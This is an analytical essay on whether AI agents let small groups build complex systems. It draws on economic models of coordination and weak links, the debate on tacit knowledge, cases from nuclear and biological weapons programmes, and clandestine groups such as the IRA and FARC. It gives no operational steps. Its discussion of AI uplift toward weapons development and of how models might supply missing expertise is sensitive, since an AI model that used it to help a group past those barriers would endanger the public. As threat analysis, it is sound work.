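# What AI agents change for small groups' ability to build complex systems

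## What complex systems are and why building them has taken many people

Some technical products, such as airliners, national telephone networks and large operating systems, have too many parts for one person to build. They require several kinds of expertise, and they work only if their parts work together. Ambitious engineering has therefore usually fallen to states and large firms, which could hire the people, train them for years and give them somewhere to work. Smaller groups, lawful or not, mostly had to choose easier projects.

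An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a code editor, a browser or laboratory software, with little human direction. One person directing a set of agents may now be able to do a project that once took a team of dozens. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a case study of software work at an established company, describes a modest version of this. One engineer directed agents that stood in for the other members of a team, and questions that crossed disciplines took minutes to settle instead of days. Some of the old limits on small groups may still hold.

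The answer matters for business because a two-person company may soon compete with one that employs two hundred. It also matters for security because the difficulty of building complex systems has protected the public from some people who meant harm, without anyone having to design or pay for that protection.

### Terms

A small group is one person to a few dozen people working without the staff, laboratories or legal cover of a state or large firm. A ten-person team inside an aerospace company doesn't count, because its members can consult the company's other specialists, such as metallurgists.

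A complex system is a technical product that draws on several kinds of expertise and has many interdependent parts that must work together for the product to work. A mile-long brick wall takes a great deal of labour but isn't complex, because a bad brick means replacing only that brick. In a complex system, one bad part can make the whole product fail, so integration, the work of making separately developed parts and stages work together as one system, is a job in its own right.

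Ackerman (2016), introducing a special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Security*, used a related term, "complex engineering", for projects by violent non-state actors, which are armed or criminal groups outside any government. Ackerman noted that researchers had rarely compared such efforts systematically, so they knew little about what decides whether they succeed. The case studies in that issue led Ackerman to conclude that at least some of these groups can manage impressive engineering while in hiding, though success is far from guaranteed, so small size has made such work harder but has not ruled it out.

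A bottleneck is the step or resource that currently limits whether, or how fast, a project succeeds. Removing one bottleneck usually exposes another. Some bottlenecks are gaps in knowledge, which can be explicit or tacit. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and pass on in words, symbols or code. Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has fully written down, and perhaps nobody can. A novice has no training in the relevant field, and an expert has professional experience in it.

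Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than they would with the other resources available to them. If 20% of novices finish a task with textbooks and a search engine, and 30% finish it when they also have AI, the uplift is ten percentage points rather than thirty, because 20% would have finished without AI.

A threat model is a structured account of who might cause harm, with what resources, through which steps, and what could stop them. Safeguards, the measures an AI provider uses to refuse, detect or block harmful use of its models, are one thing that could stop them. Team size counts as a resource because most people who want to carry out a harmful plan can't if it needs forty trained people.

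### Nobody can learn everything

Each generation of scientists and engineers starts with more to learn than the last. Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2005; journal version 2009). Newcomers can train for longer, which leaves fewer years for building anything, or master a narrower slice of the field, which makes them dependent on colleagues for the rest. As knowledge grows, we should therefore expect people to train longer, specialise more and work in bigger teams.

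Recent evidence from published science mostly fits this pattern. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) reports that teams are still growing and that papers' topics are becoming more concentrated, although the work they cite still ranges widely. Researchers with deep knowledge of a subject also tend to write papers that are cited more in the long run. Engineering may differ from academic science, but the pressure to specialise is surely similar.

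A system that requires many specialties can be out of a small group's reach even when there is little work to do, because hard work can't make up for a missing specialty. If a system needs twelve specialties and each person can master two, the team needs at least six members, even if the whole job would take only a few weeks.

Agents might lower that minimum, since one model holds explicit knowledge from many fields. In *One Developer Is All You Need*, agents covered areas where the engineer had less depth, including accessibility evaluation, some interface design and routine infrastructure code, but they did not replace deep specialist judgment. The engineer's long experience of the company and its domain was also an advantage, and the case study describes undocumented older systems and intricate business rules as much less promising places to use agents. One case can't show how far the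 minimum falls, but it suggests that agents take over the routine part of a specialty first, which helps most when a project needs only that part.

### The cost of coordination

A large team can supply the many specialists a complex system needs, but its size makes it harder to coordinate. Frederick Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book about managing software projects, that adding people to a late project makes it later. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) restates the reason, which is that communication overhead grows roughly with the square of the number of people.

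The square comes from counting pairs. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 people form 10 pairs and 50 people form 1,225. With ten times the staff, there are more than a hundred times as many pairs of people who can misunderstand each other.

Suppose every pair of team members has to talk for 15 minutes a week to keep their parts compatible. Each member would spend one hour of a 40-hour week on these talks in a team of five, and more than twelve hours in a team of fifty. The team's total time left for building rises until it has about 80 members. Beyond that, each new recruit reduces the total and slows the project.

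Real organisations do better than this because they don't have everyone negotiate with everyone else. They appoint managers, split the product into modules and agree in advance on how the modules will connect. A strict hierarchy of 50 people has 49 reporting lines. These methods work only to the extent that the parts are separable, and in a complex system they never fully are. Good organisation therefore reduces the work of coordination but doesn't remove it, and the pair count is best read as an upper limit on that work.

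The one advantage small groups have always had is that they are easier to coordinate, but they struggled to add enough workers without losing it. A person with thirty agents has enough workers, and doesn't have to keep 465 pairs of colleagues in agreement, as a team of 31 people would.

That person still has to manage the agents. Liang divides this work into specifying what the agents should do, checking the results, correcting errors and breaking the project into pieces of a suitable size. In Liang's model, each of these grows in proportion to the project, so a job twice as large takes about twice the human effort, however good the agents are. This result follows from the model's assumptions rather than from measurement, and Liang says it could fail, for example if agents learn during a task.

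Even if it holds, small groups care less about how effort grows with project size than about whether a particular project fits into the hours they have. In Liang's simulation, each decision takes 1.05 units of human effort when the agent can guess nothing of what the person wants, and 0.06 when it can guess 99%. Effort is proportional to project size in both cases, but a person with the better agent can direct a project about seventeen times as large for the same effort. In Liang's model, the best team size also shrinks as agents improve, because each member produces more work for the others to keep up with.

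### One bad part can ruin the whole

The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components. NASA launched it in cold weather in 1986, and it exploded because the cold made its rubber O-ring seals malfunction. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) presents an economic model based on this kind of failure.

In Kremer's model a product takes n tasks. A worker's skill at a task, q, is the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. The shares multiply. Expected output is

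k^a × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

where k is the amount of capital, a sets how strongly extra capital raises output, and B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if every task went perfectly. The part in brackets is what matters for small groups. With a skill of 0.95 at every task, a product of ten tasks keeps about 60% of its value on average. A product of fifty tasks keeps about 8%.

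In Kremer's model, adding workers can't make up for a lack of skill within a single chain of production. In his examples, two mediocre chefs or quarterbacks don't add up to a good one. A skilled worker is also worth more among other skilled workers, whose mistakes are less likely to waste that worker's effort, so firms end up with staff of similar quality. Skilled teams take on products with more tasks than less skilled teams, which do better with simple products. Kremer suggests that this helps explain why households and small firms do so much of the production in poor countries.

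A small group therefore has to find someone reliable for every task or attempt something with fewer tasks. A state laboratory can search the whole country for the rare person who is good at a difficult step, but four friends have to rely on whichever of them does it best, even if none of them does it well.

Faults do less damage in much real engineering than in Kremer's model. Designers add backups. If two independent units each fail 10% of the time and either one is enough, the pair fails 1% of the time. Kremer's formula doesn't allow quantity to substitute for quality in this way, though someone still has to pay for the second unit and know where it belongs. Many faults also make a product worse without making it worthless. Kremer's q can describe that kind of damage too, and the losses still multiply.

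Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI, because the gains are limited by what machines can't yet do, but may speed up its risks, because damaging one link in a chain can do great harm. He gives the examples of a financial system and a virology laboratory, which somebody might hack with a powerful enough AI. A group may need to get only one thing right to break an existing complex system, while building one requires getting nearly everything right. The difficulty of building therefore protects people less against attacks on existing systems than against harms that require building a new one.

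### What a partial speed-up is worth

If agents remove some of these difficulties but not others, simple arithmetic helps estimate how much a small group gains. People who rely on intuition tend to overestimate or underestimate the gain.

A hypothetical project might take one person 50 months, 40 for programming and 10 for everything else. If agents make the programming ten times as fast, it takes 4 months, but the other work still takes 10. The whole project then takes 14 months, so it is only about 3.6 times as fast.

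In general, if a share s of the work speeds up k times, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is 0.8 and k is 10. However large k becomes, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − s), which here is 5. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after a 1967 argument about how much faster a program can run on many processors at once. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives an example in which speeding up 20% of the work twentyfold makes the whole only 1.235 times as fast, with a ceiling of 1.25.

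Work other than programming is now the bottleneck in the imaginary project. It takes 10 of the 14 months, whereas programming used to take four fifths of the time. Halving this other work would save five months, compared with two months from doubling the agents' speed again.

The formula doesn't rule out a large effect from AI. *Between Spark and Silicon* cautions that agents may also speed up specification, debugging and checking, which changes s, and that real work isn't strictly sequential. The ceiling rises steeply with s, from 5 at 80% to 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Most of the disagreement about what one person can now build is about how much of a project falls within the agents' share, which varies by project.

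The formula also leaves out what people do with the time they save. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adapts Kremer's model to account for this. When machines take over some tasks, a worker can spend the freed time on the remaining tasks and do them better, so automating one task changes the value of automating the next. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the right thing to measure is the structure of the bottlenecks, rather than the average share of tasks open to AI.

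*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the order of steps also matters. If agents can do five of ten steps and those five come in a row, a person can hand the work over once and inspect it once at the end. If the five alternate with steps that only a person can do, the work changes hands at every step, and the waiting and checking may cancel much of the gain.

All this concerns projects that the group would finish eventually. If nobody in the group can do a necessary task, speeding up the other tasks won't get the project finished. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses a strict definition of a bottleneck, from the economist Pascual Restrepo, that is close to this idea. Under that definition, a task is a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless people or machines do ever more of the task, or each extra unit of it becomes ever more valuable. The paper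 assumes that some physical tasks fit this definition. Liang also treats physical work separately, because running an experiment or deploying hardware takes time that clever planning can't remove.

### Chains of steps

A project's chance of success is a separate question from its speed. Suppose a project has five steps that must all work, and each has an independent 50% chance of working. The project's chance of success is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3%. Now suppose agents raise the chance of success to 95% for some of the steps.

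| Steps raised from 50% to 95% | Chance that the whole project works |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| One | 6% |
| Two | 11% |
| Three | 21% |
| Four | 41% |
| All five | 77% |

Raising two steps more than triples the odds, but the project still fails about eight times in nine. Each improvement also adds more than the one before it. The first step fixed adds 3 percentage points and the last adds 36, though the work on each may be the same. A group could therefore see agents improve for a long time while its prospects barely change, and then see them improve quickly when the last weak step is fixed.

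That calculation depends heavily on the steps being independent. If one factor decides every step, such as whether the group's only engineer is competent, the steps succeed or fail together and the chance of success could be as high as 50%. Real projects fall somewhere between these two cases.

A long chain of steps will often fail even when each step is nearly certain to succeed. According to Liang, a hundred steps that each succeed 99% of the time will all succeed 36.6% of the time. At 95% a step, that falls to 0.6%. Somebody therefore has to check the work along the way. To keep each stretch between checks at least 80% reliable, a person would have to check every 4 steps at 95%, every 22 steps at 99% and every 223 steps at 99.9%. A project of a thousand steps would need 250 checks at 95% and 4 at 99.9%, which may decide whether one person can supervise it.

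### Cheap retries

So far we have assumed one try at each step. Allowing more tries makes success much more likely. A step with a 10% chance of success will succeed at least once in 20 independent tries 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). The person doing it doesn't need to become more skilled, but they must be able to keep trying after as many as 19 failures.

Retries also make a chain of steps more likely to succeed. In the earlier example of five steps that each succeed 50% of the time, suppose the group can try each step up to three times. Each step now succeeds 87.5% of the time, and the whole project 51% of the time, up from 3%. But this works only if the group can tell after each step whether it went right. If a fault shows up only when the finished product doesn't work, the group has to start again from the beginning, and three complete runs give it a 9% chance of success. Both approaches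 allow at most fifteen step attempts in total, so the difference comes from how early the group can detect a failure.

Kremer makes a similar point about production in stages, where workers can catch a mistake before anyone wastes more effort on a spoiled item. In his example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. Software suits this way of working because a programmer can write tests that a computer runs in seconds. An agent can then fail, read the error and try again without anyone watching. The same agent gets much less useful feedback in fields where a result takes weeks to appear, or where a novice cannot tell a good result from a bad one.

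The tries have to be independent as well. Suppose that half the time the group has misunderstood the problem so badly that no attempt can succeed, and otherwise each attempt works 20% of the time. A single try still has a 10% chance on average, but the chance that at least one of twenty tries succeeds is now only 49%, because repetition doesn't help a group that has misunderstood the problem. An expert adviser would help such a group more than another hundred attempts, and an agent might fill that role if it doesn't share the misunderstanding.

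Rerunning a program takes almost no time or money, while a failed physical prototype uses up parts and weeks of work. If a group is in hiding, a conspicuous failure may also end the project.

### The obstacles for a small group

Ackerman's project also identified traits that seem to help clandestine groups succeed. Rivinius (2016) summarised them in *Designing Danger* for START, a terrorism research consortium led by the University of Maryland. The groups most likely to succeed take risks, commit substantial resources for a long time, give the work to a specialised unit in a fairly secure place, persevere after setbacks, and have the necessary expertise or can easily get it. The researchers offered these as hypotheses to be tested. They predate AI agents, which could plausibly supply some of the expertise and make setbacks easier to recover from, but can't supply a secure place to work.

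A small group that wants to build a complex system faces five obstacles. The first is labour, the hours of work the project takes, and the speed-up formula applies most directly here. The second is tacit knowledge, because people who have only read about some steps can't do them reliably. The third is organisation, which means dividing the work, keeping people in agreement and integrating what they make. The fourth, for groups that need it, is secrecy, which limits whom they can recruit, whom they can ask for help and how many failures they can survive. The fifth is materials, which the group must physically obtain, along with the equipment and space to use them, and each failed attempt uses some of the materials up.

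## Tacit knowledge, or what written instructions leave out

AI agents can explain a great deal of written knowledge to anyone who asks. This helps a small group less when much of what the group needs to know was never written down.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he pointed out that people can ride a bicycle without being able to say how they keep their balance, and can pick out a familiar face among a million without knowing how they recognise it. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), a historical article in a CIA journal, quotes his shortest summary of the idea: "we can know more than we can tell".

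Polanyi gave a rule for balancing on a bicycle: a rider tipping over by an angle a at speed v should steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/a. A beginner who had memorised this rule would still fall off before working out the radius. Similarly, Polanyi noted that someone who has learned a driving manual by heart still has to find out at the wheel what its words mean in practice. He concluded that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, because even the clearest instruction depends on a reader who knows how to apply it.

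If Polanyi is right, every successful project uses tacit knowledge, even an easy one such as assembling a bookcase. We therefore learn very little about how hard a project is from knowing that it needs tacit knowledge. To judge the difficulty, we need to know what kind it needs, whether the group already has it, and how long it would take to get.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, began studying tacit knowledge in the early 1970s by looking at how physicists learned to build a new type of laser. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge: relational, somatic and collective.

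Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if they took the trouble. Collins's *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* calls it tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that you need it. For example, a friend's cake recipe may fail in your kitchen because the friend's oven runs hot and they didn't think to mention it.

Much of what the laser builders had to learn was relational. Collins and Thorne (2026) recall in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that physicists working from circuit diagrams naturally put one heavy component on the bench, and their lasers didn't work. Physicists who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the component upside down just above the laser, which kept a connecting wire short. They didn't need to know that the wire's length mattered. Once people understood the reason,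 they could write it down.

Text can carry relational knowledge once somebody writes it down. A photograph can carry it even earlier, since a picture of a working laser would show where the component sat whether or not the photographer knew why. An interactive agent can do more than either because it can ask about the oven, look at a picture of the bench, or work out from the physics that the wire is too long, even if nobody has written down the answer to that exact problem.

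Agents are at a disadvantage with things that experts only say aloud. Collins and Thorne argue that new scientific knowledge forms mostly in conversation within small, closed groups, which a model trained on text has no access to. Their example is a professional-looking paper that specialists in gravitational waves decided to ignore. Many of the specialists' reasons came from long acquaintance with the field, such as never having heard of the journal or the author. Models that take in speech could narrow this gap, as Collins and Thorne accept, but someone would still have to give them access to the conversations.

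Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins believes that people could in principle make it explicit, as Polanyi's formula for balancing does. But knowing the formula doesn't give anyone the skill. Video gives a learner something to imitate, and an agent with a camera could point out mistakes as a coach does, which might reduce the practice needed but wouldn't replace it.

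People disagree about how much practice laboratory work takes. Olvera's essay *Tacit Knowledge*, written for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, reports that students sometimes try pipetting (moving small, exact amounts of liquid) more than fifty times before it works. A reader who had done similar work replied that the essay exaggerated slightly, and that basic coordination and first-year chemistry are enough for most of the work. Neither offers measurements, and both could be right about different tasks.

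Machines can also make a manual skill unnecessary. Dennis describes how PCR, a method of copying DNA, at first depended on each laboratory having one technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built the skill into equipment that laboratories could buy, so users only had to learn to run the machine. Olvera expects robots to take over more laboratory skills in the same way, although for now experts have to tune each automated system for a particular job.

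Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. To ride a bicycle through traffic, a rider needs not only balance but also a sense of when drivers will give way, which differs from city to city and changes over time. No rule book or set of pictures covers all of this knowledge, and Collins doesn't think anyone can make it explicit in the foreseeable future. Technical work involves collective tacit knowledge too. In his analysis of a master baker, a machine can do much of the baking but can't judge how imperfect a loaf may be, which depends on what people will accept.

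Language models make the category of collective tacit knowledge harder to apply, because the rules of language are a standard example of it and the models are fluent. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, accepts that language models come much closer to human socialisation than earlier AI did, but argues that they lack the early upbringing in which people learn to tell truth from lies. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, doubts Collins's case for collective knowledge because the evidence for it involves only people interacting with one another. If Turner is right, an agent that interacts with enough people might pick up this knowledge too.

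An agent can often use tacit knowledge itself instead of passing it on to a person. Polanyi noted that medical students struggle for weeks to see meaningful shapes in a lung X-ray, and he thought that neither words nor pictures could convey this trained perception. An AI model that has learned to read X-rays can't convey it either, but a person who has the model may not need to learn it. In software, agents can do much of the work themselves, and the work takes no manual skill. The remaining tacit knowledge is mostly relational, such as knowledge of the undocumented older systems that *One Developer Is All You Need* describes as poor places to use agents. At a laboratory bench, an agent can observe and advise, but without a robot a person still has to do the physical work.

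### The uninvention of nuclear weapons

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, despite the common claim that the knowledge of how to make them will always exist. They accept that textbook physics will survive, but say that designing and building the weapons also takes tacit knowledge, which exists only in people. If those people died without training successors, the knowledge would die with them, and a later generation would have to go through something like the original invention again.

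Much of their evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the first American bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American project who was spying for the Soviet Union, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority, yet their copy took four years, slightly longer than the original had taken. Britain also began by trying to make a copy, and it too took longer than the American project, even though several British scientists had worked on the original.

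MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who stressed that computer programs of up to a million lines hadn't removed the need for human judgement. At most a few dozen people in the country had full experience of the work. According to Dennis, it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into one of them.

The four years are weaker evidence than they look. The Soviet Union was recovering from a devastating war and had to create an entire nuclear industry, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from missing know-how. We also don't know how long the work would have taken without Fuchs's documents. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that nothing in their research rules out people building a crude device reasonably quickly if they are prepared to take short cuts. Their argument is strongest for weapons built to the standards of an established nuclear power.

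Dennis offers a cleaner comparison, between two American laboratories. In 1952 the government set up a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California. Its designers could read everything the first laboratory had written down, but their first two tests failed. They were also trying new designs and materials, so inexperience wasn't the only cause.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme without stopping it. Early attempts fail more often, and the work costs more and takes longer, which gives other governments time to react. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a much larger system that also includes materials, institutions and shared meanings. On that view, a country would need to do more than let its experts retire to uninvent nuclear weapons.

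Countries that acquired the missing skills usually did so by training their own people. Carrigan (2007) found in *Learning to build the bomb* that successful nuclear programmes almost never recruited foreigners for significant work, but often sent their first generation of scientists to laboratories abroad and then brought them home. Trial and error filled other gaps. Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information for one kind of machine, but kept losing machines until they discovered a simple precaution. Carrigan estimates that this probably delayed them by weeks. Someone who knew the precaution could have explained it in one sentence, though an outsider might have attributed the failures to a lack of some deep skill.

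### The Nth Country Experiment

The best-known evidence that people can do a lot with open sources comes from the same laboratory at Livermore. In the 1960s American officials worried about which country would be the next, or "nth", to get the bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) describes how the laboratory tried to find out what such a country could do. Between May 1964 and April 1967 it employed three physicists who had recently finished their PhDs and had little or no experience of nuclear physics, and asked them to design a weapon from public information. One left after a few months and another replaced him, so two of them did most of the work. *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012) notes that they also had computer support.

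The physicists chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because it was more interesting. After three years they had a design, and officials' reactions convinced them that they had succeeded. The National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, reports the experiment's conclusion that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon.

Others at the time were less sure. In a critique included in the laboratory's report, two scientists, Eby and Germain, found that the laboratory's computer programs gave different figures from the pair's, and called confidence in the expected yield unwarranted. The museum quotes Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, who found nothing in the report to suggest that anyone except the young physicists expected the design to work as planned. Livermore's first two tests are a reason to take these doubts seriously,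 because they failed even though their designers had far more information.

Whether or not the design would have worked, the experiment is good evidence that people with general training in physics can get far with a library and a computer. Wellerstein later commented in Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes* that heavy secrecy isn't what would stop a country with three PhD physicists from designing a weapon. The experiment is much weaker evidence about novices. People with a physics PhD have trained for years and know things a novice doesn't, such as which published numbers to trust and when a result looks wrong.

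The experiment also doesn't show whether the physicists could have made what they designed, because they built nothing. They identified the supply of material as a major problem, and estimated that a single processing plant would cost about $60 million at the prices of the time, plus about $10 million a year to run. AI agents can speed up the reading and calculating in such a project most. By the speed-up formula, this helps the project only to the extent that design was holding it back.

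### A factory with all the documents

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, uses a Soviet case about production rather than design to argue against "de-skilling", the belief that new technologies remove the need for expertise. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley notes that people have predicted this about one innovation in biology after another since the 1980s, and now predict it about AI.

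An institute in Russia designed a biological weapon and sent it to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, for production. The factory received extensive instructions and samples, but took five years to succeed. Its staff overcame the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the factory's equipment, staff and local conditions took another three years of experiments and testing, and the product differed from the original.

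More than half the delay thus seems to have come from adapting the process to the site. The visiting team couldn't have handed over a finished method, because nobody had yet made the process work there. Better documents would have helped with the gaps in knowledge but wouldn't have removed the need to experiment. Still, the factory was trying to produce a military weapon for a superpower. A small group with a less ambitious goal might avoid some of these problems, though it would lack the factory's trained staff and the support of a state.

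Ouagrham-Gormley attributes such delays to the tacit knowledge that individuals, teams and organisations hold. Individuals have personal skills built up over years, some of them unconscious. Passing these on takes long side-by-side work, and often neither person notices what the other has learned. Teams have communal knowledge that no single member has in full, much as a band that has played together for years can do things its members can't explain separately. This knowledge tends to disappear if the team breaks up. Organisations hold knowledge in their working habits, which may help or hinder people in learning from one another. She argues that replicating past work requires all of these kinds of knowledge, and that no individual can have them all.

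Someone who builds alone with AI agents has no human team to lose, and agents that exchange written messages leave a record of what they did. But that person can't draw on what an experienced team has learned together, and would have to rediscover it or do without.

Ouagrham-Gormley also claims that novices can't judge an AI's advice. Its laboratory instructions can contain critical errors that someone without training wouldn't spot. Even perfect instructions wouldn't give a novice the skill to carry them out or adjust them to local conditions.

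How much the errors matter depends on how common they are. Suppose a task takes thirty instructions, and each has an independent 2% chance of containing a serious mistake. A novice who follows them all has a 55% chance of avoiding any serious mistakes. An expert who catches nine in ten mistakes faces an effective error rate of 0.2% and has a 94% chance. If a better model makes only a tenth as many mistakes, the novice's chance also rises to 94%, with no improvement in the novice's judgement. This part of the argument therefore weakens as models improve. The part about practical skill and local conditions weakens less, because even correct instructions don't provide that skill or knowledge of those conditions.

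### The argument that words can be enough

Brent and McKelvey (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research institute RAND. They think that AI safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier and use inadequate tests of what models can do. In their view, this may create a false sense of security and make an attack more likely.

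They start from the premise that people can put much supposedly tacit knowledge into words. Drawing on past efforts to document difficult laboratory work, they identify what a technical project needs to succeed and argue that language models can describe it. This is convincing for relational knowledge, which people can describe by definition, but less so for bodily skill or for what a team knows only together. Ouagrham-Gormley objects that analysts define tacit knowledge narrowly, as a collection of tips that people can say aloud, which makes it easy to conclude that better tools can supply it.

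Their next premise is that someone can do difficult technical work without a mentor. Their example is a Norwegian extremist who completed complex chemical work alone and used the result in an attack. One such case proves that a mentor isn't always necessary, but we can't infer from it how often people who try this succeed, since many failures never become known. We should be equally cautious about single failures, such as that of Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult whose specialists failed with biological weapons. Chemistry and biology also differ enough that success in one is only weak evidence about the other. Olvera points out that contamination too slight to matter in chemistry can multiply in a living culture.

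The last premise is that AI models can supply the necessary words. Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about a demanding task in virology, and judged their guidance accurate. Models have improved a great deal since then, so their knowledge is probably less of a limit now, although safeguards may stop them from sharing it. The dialogues didn't test what a novice could do with the models' guidance.

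From these premises, Brent and McKelvey conclude that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. This follows fairly easily if "guide" means giving accurate advice, but if it means that the user would succeed, they also need the premise that a person with accurate advice can carry it out. Ouagrham-Gormley denies that premise, and the single case of the Norwegian isn't enough to establish it.

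The two sides are closer on how to study the problem. Brent and McKelvey want tests that cover all the key elements of a successful project. Ouagrham-Gormley wants analysts to consider the whole development process, including the later production stages, and to observe what scientists who use AI can do with it. Either approach would be better than asking a model textbook questions.

### Where the disagreement lies

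Some of the disagreement is about the word "tacit". MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition, which Carrigan quotes, covers knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Brent and McKelvey are mostly concerned with knowledge that people could write down but haven't. Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that some tacit knowledge is of this kind, but her argument depends on knowledge that people can't write down. Both sides could be right if agents supply most of the first kind and very little of the second.

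Historical cases are a poor guide to which kind matters more. Collins observes that relational knowledge feels the same as the other kinds to people who lack it, because until somebody makes it explicit, they can get it only by spending time with those who have it. The visiting team that solved problems at Stepnogorsk may have passed on skills that nobody could put into words, details that nobody had thought to write down, or both. The five-year delay is compatible with either, but an agent could help much more with the details than with the skills.

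As an invented example, suppose a project depends on ten pieces of unwritten knowledge, and a group working alone has an independent 50% chance of discovering each one. It will find all ten about 0.1% of the time. If an agent can supply eight of them, the group has to discover only two, and its chance rises to 25%. That 256-fold increase would concern Brent and McKelvey, but the group would still fail three times in four, as Ouagrham-Gormley would expect. Evidence that most groups would still fail therefore doesn't show that AI makes little difference.

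The two sides also assume different standards of success. Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that all the reservoirs are necessary is about replicating past work or adapting it to a new purpose, and her main examples are state programmes. A group that would accept a cruder result might need less knowledge, as MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded about nuclear weapons. It is hard to say how much less, because a crude version may still require most of the same stages.

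Feedback can also help a novice who can't judge advice, because they may still be able to see whether it worked and go back to the agent with the result. The Iranian engineers found their missing precaution in roughly this way, though without an agent. Learning from results is harder in biology, where Olvera warns that a novice's cultures might fail for weeks before the novice understood why, if the novice ever did. An agent that could diagnose the failure from a description or a photograph would shorten that time, but only if the novice noticed and reported the right things. Researchers can test this by giving novices real laboratory tasks with and without AI.

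## What clandestine groups have managed to build, and where they failed

Laboratory tasks can test whether AI improves a novice's technique, but not whether a group in hiding could pay for a project, keep it going for years and recover when something goes wrong. The best evidence on those questions comes from groups that tried to build complex systems before AI agents existed.

Ackerman's special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Security* covers six projects by clandestine groups, which START lists as the Provisional IRA's mortars, the Colombian guerrilla army FARC's submarines, the Zetas drug cartel's radio network in Mexico, Hamas's tunnels from Gaza into Israel, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's chemical and nuclear weapons programmes, and the Pakistani nuclear scientist A.Q. Khan's smuggling network. The researchers worked from shared framing questions, and Ackerman (2016) compared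 their findings in a closing article.

Most of these organisations were much larger than a few dozen people. FARC had thousands of fighters, and Hamas governed a territory. The cases are therefore better evidence of how hiding affects engineering than of what a small group can build.

### Projects that worked

The Provisional IRA, which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, made its own mortars and kept improving them for almost as long as it was active. In *The Provisional Irish Republican Army*, Ackerman traces the programme to a tactical need and credits its success to good organisation and the group's access to materials, expertise and places to work. In February 1985 a mortar attack killed nine police officers at a base in Newry, the worst loss the Northern Irish police ever suffered. The authorities then began a large building scheme to protect their bases. The IRA went on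 using mortars into the 1990s, and the programme ended with the peace process rather than a technical failure.

Over about two decades, FARC, which took part in the cocaine trade, went from using disposable speedboats to reusable submarines that could carry more than ten tons. Jacome (2016), in *The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) and the Development of Narco-Submarines*, describes this as a step-by-step response to better detection, during which the group systematically gathered information and expertise. START attributes the success to money, people, influence, safe havens and a culture of learning.

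Professionals supplied some of the expertise in the submarine trade. Small Wars Journal reports that some smugglers hired Russian engineers during an early period of trial and error. In 2011, according to StrategyPage, Colombian police arrested eighteen members of a gang that specialised in building these vessels, including five serving or retired members of the navy. Such builders worked for the wider drug trade, so it isn't clear how much of the engineering was FARC's own. FARC's part in the trade ended with a peace deal. CIMSEC's *Narcosubmarines* notes that more than 7,000 former fighters moved into reintegration camps under the deal.

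The Zetas began as a paramilitary unit, mostly deserters from the Mexican army and police. *Los Zetas and Proprietary Radio Network Development* (Halverson, 2016) describes how they built an encrypted radio network that eventually reached from Texas to Guatemala and survived from 2006 to 2011 despite the government and rival cartels. Popular Science's *Radio Tecnico* traces the work to the owner of a radio shop. A news story on the website of CNAS, a Washington security think tank, includes the view that the cartels used their radios locally (CNAS, 2011), so the network may have been less integrated than its reach suggests.

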